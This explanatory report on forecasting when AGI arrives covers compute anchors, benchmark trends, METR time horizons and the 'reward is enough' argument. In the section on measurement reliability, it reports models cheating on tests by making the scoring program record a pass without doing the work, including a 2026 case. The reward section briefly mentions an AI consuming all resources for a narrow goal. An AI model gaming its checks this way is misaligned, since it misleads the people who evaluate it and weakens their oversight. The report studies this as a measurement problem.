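The lifetime anchor, the lowest of the anchors, is hard to believe. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year from 2020 to 2026, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP now is equivalent to about 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is 36 times the lifetime median, yet few people think AGI has arrived. If compute adjusted for algorithmic progress grew 15-fold a year, the largest run would pass the short-horizon median in about two years and the evolution median in just under ten.

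METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that growth in compute does not explain the recent speed-up in AI progress, which complicates estimates based on compute. Measuring effective compute as a single number may also obscure differences between kinds of improvement. For example, an advance that reduces the compute needed to train a model on text does not necessarily help the model learn from a week of failed experiments.

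### Can the growth continue?

Ten more years of 15-fold growth would require companies to keep finding money, power, chips and data on an unprecedented scale, as they have so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

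Part of this growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total, which increased 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026.

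Money is probably the hardest limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected in June that the largest cloud companies would make capital investments of $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching 1% of world output. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, fourfold annual growth in computing power would require investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Merely doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% of today's world output. Investors would invest that much only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

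Electricity supply has kept up better than one might expect. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. (A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.) If the 2027 figure is 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold in the previous two years. More efficient chips would make up some of the difference.

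The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in 2026, a sign that demand is growing faster than supply. But the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters, so production is still expanding quickly.

More spending may help less with data than with any other limit. In 2022 a reader of Cotra's update compared an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text with the 22 trillion data points in her median case. That estimate was too low, since Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. In the worked example, though, when effective compute reaches 10³¹ FLOP, the training run uses about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP and better algorithms account for the rest. By the Chinchilla rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, that run should use nearly 800 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as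 Llama 3. Developers can add video, audio and text written by other models, or shift more of the training to reinforcement learning. It is not yet known whether these substitutes follow the same scaling law.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a related reason. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting models work longer on each question. Both began with a tiny share of the compute, so developers could increase them tenfold, then tenfold again, without building many more data centres. Once they take up a large share, they can grow only as fast as total compute. Ord also argues that reinforcement learning already yields much less improvement per FLOP than training on text. Letting a model work longer also costs money every time someone uses it, whereas a developer pays for training once. His argument assumes that researchers won't find much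 more efficient methods, but finding such methods has kept effective compute growing so fast.

Governments could also intervene by restricting computing power, which is easier to control than ideas because chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Cotra's model doesn't include this possibility, so her dates apply only if no one deliberately halts development.

Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop when the growth of compute slows. Companies that keep investment constant still add chips every year, and the chips keep improving. How much a slowdown delays AGI depends on how much effective compute AGI requires. In the example here, effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, grows 15-fold a year for two years, and then growth slows in one or both. Algorithmic progress might slow along with compute because researchers need compute to test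 new ideas.

| Yearly growth after the first two years | Wait for 10³¹ FLOP | Wait for 10³⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 5 times, algorithms 3 times | 3.7 years | 7.9 years |
| Compute 2 times, algorithms 3 times | 4.5 years | 10.9 years |
| Compute 2 times, algorithms 1.5 times | 6.1 years | 16.6 years |

If 10³¹ FLOP is enough for AGI, even the sharper slowdown delays it by only two and a half years, because much of the required growth in computing power happens before the slowdown begins. If AGI requires 10³⁶ FLOP, the same slowdown more than doubles the wait, and a forecast that assumes today's growth continues would be almost nine years too early.

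## Trends in benchmark scores and in the length of tasks AI can do

Because nobody knows how much compute AGI requires, other forecasters start from what AI systems can already do. They plot scores against release dates and extend the trend to estimate when it will reach the level of AGI. This requires a scale that can still measure improvement after years of progress, which a single benchmark rarely provides.

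### How quickly tests saturate

Epoch AI points out that benchmarks are as uninformative near zero as they are near full marks, because a bad model and a much worse one both get 0%. Models move through the middle range quickly. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing scores about 25%. In Epoch AI's records, Claude 2 scored 35% in July 2023 and Grok 4 scored 87% in July 2025.

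FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, took even less time to saturate. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50. The corrections are far too small to explain the rise.

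Near-perfect scores on Tier 4 show that a model can solve very hard problems that someone else has chosen, stated precisely and already answered. A research mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth asking, often without knowing whether they have an answer. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later suggests that the skill was real and extended beyond the test. But Tier 4 tests only mathematics, so the scores can't show how well a model would manage a hospital ward or a sales team.

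### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Old tests saturate and new ones start near zero, but for a while the same models take both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, use this overlap to put all the results on one scale, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

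C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the known scores, which works even if no model has been run on every benchmark.

Here is an invented example with three models and two tests that have the same steepness.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
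| Model A | 50% | 0.3% |
| Model B | 95% | 5% |
| Model C | 99.7% | 50% |

The formula gives B the same lead over A as C has over B. On the old test alone, C's lead over B is less than five percentage points, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide it.

Epoch AI scales its scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. On OpenAI's internal version of the score, the rate since August 2025 is 16.4 points a year.

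Progress has been faster since 2024, but perhaps not in all fields. Epoch AI found that it sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a program can check the answers.

The ECI is good for comparing rates of progress, but it can't produce a date for AGI by itself because nobody knows which score would correspond to AGI. A difference of ten points also has no direct meaning outside the benchmarks in the index.

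### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, time. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure.

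1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each has a result that a program can score.
2. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For tasks without a successful attempt, a researcher estimates the time.
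3. The model attempts each task six to eight times through a harness. METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail and looks for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task of length t is

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate:

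horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4. Before METR enlarged its task suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR's report on the model, as cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These horizons imply a slope of about 0.8, which we can use in the formula to get the other two rows here.

| Success rate | Length of task for GPT-5 |
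|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

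### From three minutes to a working week

METR (2026) published the first five rows of this table in January 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
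| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too wide to be useful |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in step 4. The curve-fitting program had penalised steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The first five rows predate the correction, but the figure for Opus 4.6 includes it.

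When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR's David Rein had already said of Opus 4.6 that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

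### When the horizon would reach a month

A working month is about 167 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait is

doubling time × log₂(167 / current horizon)

Reaching this length from 16 hours takes about 3.4 doublings. The doubling time depends on the years included. METR's January data give 89 days for models released since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports a recent doubling time of possibly four months. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives 6.8 months, or 207 days, for the longer trend.

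The last column starts from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, which Naam puts at about four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A one-month horizon is 5.4 doublings from there.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months | 21 to 22 months |
| 207 days | 23 months | 37 months |

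Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon would reach a month between January 2027 and February 2028, and the 80% horizon between July 2027 and April 2029. The November figures fall toward the early end. Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes 2.1 doublings, or a little over seven months at the new rate. Counting from Astra's release, the horizon would reach a month in about April 2027.

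The ECI gives a similar pace. Naam notes that among the models METR has tested, five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This only weakly confirms the pace, because both measures rely heavily on programming tasks and other problems whose answers a program can check.

### How reliable the measurements are

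The length of a horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. Any forecast of month-long tasks based on that suite therefore extrapolates far beyond the data.

A few tasks can also change the result substantially. When METR counted only the tasks it had kept private, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap mostly reflects the small number of tasks. The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of the true length, and the longest times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR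 can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at four months per doubling it moves a forecast date by about five months, whereas the choice between an 89-day and a 207-day doubling time moves it by 13 months. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to its more skilled contractors, because the longest tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

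Cheating adds another difficulty, because a model may make the scoring program report a pass without doing the work, and METR has to decide how to score that attempt. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, with four honest successes, four failures and two cheats. The success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 50% if METR drops them, and 60% if they count as passes. With a slope of 0.6, close to Opus 4.6's, these rates give 50% horizons of about 4, 8 and 16 hours. METR faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It got three figures, depending on how it scored the cheating, and considers none of them robust.

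### Exponential or faster?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that an exponential curve, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, fit the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. The pace has since increased. In METR's January 2026 data, the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

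Some of that acceleration comes from the change of task suite. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The switch lowered the estimate for GPT-4 by between 35% and 57%, depending on the version, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR considers the new suite better but acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that time horizons grow even faster when measured against human reliability. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so it is odd to require the same success rate from a model at every length. The essay instead finds the longest task at which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and the essay estimates that it will reach human level in about 2026 or 2027. By this measure, growth must eventually outpace any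 exponential, because a model that beats people at every length has no finite horizon.

The reasoning is sound, but it relies on human failure rates, which are among the weakest parts of METR's data. A contractor who gives up on a ten-hour task after an afternoon counts as a failure, even if they would have finished it as an employee. If such failures are common, the human curve falls too steeply and models seem to overtake people too soon. The ordinary horizon is a safer basis for a forecast, and its 3.6-month doubling time in November shows no sign of the slowdown Ord expects.

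### Would a month-long horizon be AGI?

METR (2026) stresses that the time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an AI can work independently. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. Each task also has to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves, so a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. A month-long horizon is therefore a narrower ability than doing an employee's job for a month.

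METR times people who are new to each task. They are more like new hires or freelancers than employees who know the company's code, and Naam cites estimates that such employees could be up to ten times faster. A task that takes METR's testers a month might therefore take an experienced employee about two days.

The horizon also depends on the reliability required. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. The gap is partly a product of the formula, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole fitted curve. When METR replaced all of the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon dropped to nine hours and the 80% horizon almost doubled. But an employer who can't easily check the work needs a success rate well above 80%, and METR's suite can't measure the horizon at 99%.

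In 2025, METR compared time horizons across areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends starting from different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some task is a hundred times shorter than for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. This short delay assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate, but METR has little data from outside software.

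The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, calls the premise flawed, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives that criticism some support. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian found that human time hardly predicts difficulty for AI among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. For tasks shorter than 2 minutes or longer than 30, the relationship is close to the one METR assumes, so the finding affects the history of the trend more than its extension to longer tasks.

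The most serious doubt is that the tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores the result, no other people or AI systems are involved, resources are seldom tight, and few tasks punish a single mistake. METR found that models do worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when it judges the quality of the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Models have also improved on real work, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. But a horizon measured on tidy tasks is probably closer to an upper limit on what models can do in an office than to an estimate of it.

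In its November report, METR tested this directly with tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are short compared with a working week, so a system with a very long time horizon on one kind of work can fail at an afternoon's work of another kind.

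A month-long horizon would not by itself meet any of the main definitions of AGI, because they all cover far more than software. It would be strong evidence that AI can do most well-specified programming, which matters for timelines mainly because AI research involves so much of it.

### Evidence from real work

In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on large open-source projects that they already knew well. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The leading models then had horizons of about an hour on METR's suite, so a horizon of that length on well-defined tasks did not mean that AI would speed up developers who knew their code.

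METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, was less conclusive. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). The true saving was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. The trials suggest that AI went from slowing experts down to helping them within about a year, although neither result in the follow-up was statistically significant.

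AI companies now publish figures on agents that work alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. One can fit METR's curve to each month's two success rates by treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale.

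| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, not much slower than on METR's suite, but it is still only about one-eighteenth of a working week. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Each curve has only two points, so the extrapolation to short tasks is fragile, but Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes for Google. He argues that forecasts based on METR's chart increasingly overstate real ability.

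That argument is convincing for reliable work but weaker for the 50% horizon. OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. And the researchers know their own projects well, so a task that takes them two hours may take METR's contractors many more. A tenfold difference would account for most of the 18-fold gap.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models, including the newest, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index.

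## The argument that learning from reward leads to general intelligence

Benchmark trends show how fast AI is improving, but not why the improvement should lead to general ability. Some reinforcement-learning researchers offer an explanation, arguing that an agent learning to maximise reward in a rich enough environment would have to acquire all the abilities people associate with intelligence. If they are right, game-playing systems such as AlphaGo are early, limited versions of a general agent.

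### Reinforcement learning, stated formally

At each step, an agent is in a state s and chooses an action a. It then receives a reward r, which is a single number, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0.95, the agent looks about 20 steps ahead.

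*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses a playground slide as an example. In this version, with simpler numbers, an agent at the bottom can rest and earn 1 point or climb and earn nothing. From the top it always slides down and earns 5 points.

| Policy | Rewards | Return at γ = 0.2 | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rest | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1.25 | 10 |
| Always climb | 0, 5, 0, 5, … | 1.04 | 23.7 |

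A short-sighted agent should rest and a patient one should climb. But the agent doesn't know the rules at first, so it has to give up a point to find out what reward the slide gives. It must then work out that the 5 points came from the earlier climb. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, list both problems, exploration and delayed reward, among the central issues of the field.

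Many agents deal with delayed reward by learning a value function, an estimate of the return they can expect from each state. For the patient climber, the top has a value of 26.3 and the bottom 23.7. Once the climber has learned these values, it can treat reaching the top as progress, even though climbing itself brings no reward.

### Intelligence as reward across all environments

Games, exams and jobs can all be described as environments that give rewards. Legg and Hutter therefore define an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across every environment that a computer could simulate:

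Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total can't exceed 1, so they don't need a discount factor. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

This weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should predict 10 next, even though a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

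Here is an invented example with four environments.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat one action | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Alternate two actions | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Copy a signal | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.13 |

The simple learner scores over 100 times higher, and the gap would be far larger with a realistic program length for chess. Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program for the same reason. They note that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

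By this measure, an agent that learns chess, Go and 50 video games is more intelligent than one that learns only chess, and a fully general agent is further along the same scale. But any list of real games makes up a tiny share of the measure's total weight, so success at 50 games matters mainly as evidence that the agent could learn many other things.

The measure can't be used to work out how far along the scale AGI is. Nobody can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter suggest that people may not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Because people might score poorly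 on the scale, it is a bad guide to when AI will match them.

### "Reward is enough"

Legg and Hutter's measure adds up rewards from many environments. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argue that one reward in one environment could be sufficient if the environment is as complex as the natural world. David Silver, who played a central role in AlphaGo, wrote the paper with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at DeepMind. Their argument has roughly this form:

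1. A single reward signal can represent a wide variety of goals.
2. In a rich environment, earning a lot of reward requires perception, language, planning, social skill and the other abilities associated with intelligence.
3. An agent that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities.
4. A powerful enough agent can learn to maximise reward by trial and error.
5. Such an agent, placed in a rich environment, would therefore become an AGI.

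Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward matters little, because many different goals require the same abilities. A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels about the hiding places. A robot rewarded for a clean kitchen might need language to predict a mess from a conversation. They think that even rewarding an agent for each round pebble it collects could lead it to invent new tools or set up a pebble-collecting company.

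The argument is convincing up to the third step, but only because it assumes an agent that already succeeds. If a task can't be done without language, anything that does it well must have language. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and supported by repeated assertion rather than specific evidence. That is too harsh on the fourth step, which is an empirical claim. Silver and colleagues support it with game-playing and robotics systems, but admit that these operate in far narrower environments than animals do. They also don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need.

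### The case for learning from experience

The success of language models after 2021 seemed to favour learning from human text over learning from reward. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reply that there is a limit to how far human data can advance AI. They claim that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model. Human data also lacks the theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

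Human ratings also limit what an agent can learn. If an expert scores a recipe by reading it, the agent can't learn that an odd-looking recipe makes a delicious cake. It could learn this if people ate the cake and reported how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call this kind of reward "grounded" because it measures the consequences of an action. They want agents to learn from such rewards over months or years, act directly on computers and laboratory equipment, and plan by predicting the effects of their actions.

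They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning worked in simulations, where rewards are precise, but never extended to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect it to succeed now because agents can act in many more settings and newer methods can handle open-ended reasoning. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

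AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can take a system beyond its human examples, but weaker evidence that a system can do without them. The same is true of the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since Claude also started from human text. If the proof is correct, training on human data did not prevent Claude from contributing something new to mathematics. That would not refute Silver and Sutton, who object to relying on human data alone.

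Silver is now trying to reduce that reliance much further. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he left Google DeepMind to start a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, which he says aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". By April 2026 the company had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, without an established commercial product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026).

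In June, Ineffable Intelligence chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September, it added six "cofounders", including former DeepMind researchers (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Investors take the idea seriously, but their funding isn't evidence that the method works. Sutton, who recently won the Turing Award, presented the case for learning from experience in a talk that Amii published as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

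### Can one number express every goal?

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) objects that intelligent agents have to balance several goals, and that a single number can't always represent the balance they want. The usual way to combine goals is a weighted sum.

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Cautious | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

An owner who wants at least 3 points of each would choose the balanced policy. But if the weights add up to 1, that policy always scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights makes the robot choose the balanced policy.

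A designer could instead reward the lower of the two scores, which would favour the balanced policy. But a single number can't represent every set of preferences. If safety and speed can both vary continuously, for example, it can't represent those of an owner who always puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that has seen only one combined reward has no basis for adapting when its goal changes. An agent that learns about speed and safety separately can switch to a new goal almost immediately. This matters for AGI, which has to take on new goals frequently.

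The best reply to this objection is that evolution selects for reproductive success alone, yet it produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial agent might develop internal rewards in the same way, but think designing them is more practical. Their objection is therefore stronger as advice about building AGI than as a proof that a single reward can't produce it. Silver and Sutton themselves now propose a more flexible reward function, which combines different measurements according to what the user asks for.

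Vamplew and colleagues also consider it dangerous to rely on a single reward. They compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment about an AI that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. Silver and Sutton reply that people could correct a bad reward as problems appear, though they grant that this isn't guaranteed to work.

Abel and colleagues proved a different limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, or on the step from one state to the next, and they showed that it can't express some tasks. A simple example shows how this can happen. A robot paints two doors red or blue, and its owner wants them to match. The state tells the robot which door it is painting but not the colour of the other one. Let R₁ and B₁ be the rewards for painting the first door red or blue, and R₂ and B₂ the rewards for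 the second. Then

(R₁ + R₂) + (B₁ + B₂) = (R₁ + B₂) + (B₁ + R₂)

The two matching results have the same combined reward as the two mismatched ones, so the matches can't both be better than both mismatches. The problem disappears if the state records the first door's colour. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines similar limits for tasks with several objectives and tasks where risk matters.

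These results do little to weaken the argument in "Reward is enough". Its environments can respond to the whole history of interaction, so the reward for the second door could depend on the first. The paper also claims that pursuing one suitable reward produces many abilities, which could be true even if some other goals can't be written as rewards. Abel and colleagues leave open whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

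### Does reward carry enough information?

Yann LeCun's objection is more relevant to timelines. In a 2016 lecture, he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning to predict the world without human labels is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. He argued that a reward provides only a few bits of information now and then, whereas predicting the next frames of a video can provide millions.

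A 200-move game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so the reward provides at most one bit of information. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can get up to 17 bits from each token it predicts, or about 3,300 bits from a 200-token passage. The real figure is lower because much of any text is predictable, but it is still far more than one bit.

Silver and colleagues answer that an agent can learn from much more than its reward. It can predict what it will observe next, watch other agents, and use its value function to get feedback at every step. They add that prediction alone doesn't tell an agent what to do.

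This is a good defence of reward as the agent's goal, but making it means accepting much of LeCun's point about where the agent's knowledge comes from. Today's language models fit his description fairly well, since developers train them first on prediction and then with rewards. An agent that started with no knowledge and learned only from rare rewards would probably need an enormous amount of experience.

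### What would turn the argument into a forecast

Even if reward is enough in principle, AGI could be three years away or three hundred. The wait depends on how many attempts an agent needs and how long each one takes. If it needs N attempts lasting τ each, and developers run c copies at s times real speed, the training time is

Nτ / (cs)

The table uses an invented job whose outcome takes a month to appear, with 10,000 copies learning at once.

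| Attempts needed | Real time | Simulation at 1,000 times real speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 month | 44 minutes |
| 1 million | 8.3 years | 3 days |
| 100 million | 833 years | 10 months |

Even these figures are optimistic, because later attempts have to learn from earlier ones, so they can't all run at once. Games are easy to simulate quickly, but companies and drug trials are not. Silver and Sutton themselves expect the time needed for real-world trials to slow AI progress. The effective horizon length in Cotra's compute model reflects the same issue.

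A forecaster could learn more about N by testing whether skills transfer. If they do, an agent that has learned 50 games should need far fewer attempts to learn the 51st than a new agent would. If it doesn't, the agent has a collection of separate skills, and each new occupation could require as much training as the first. Transfer from games to office work would be much stronger evidence than transfer between games.

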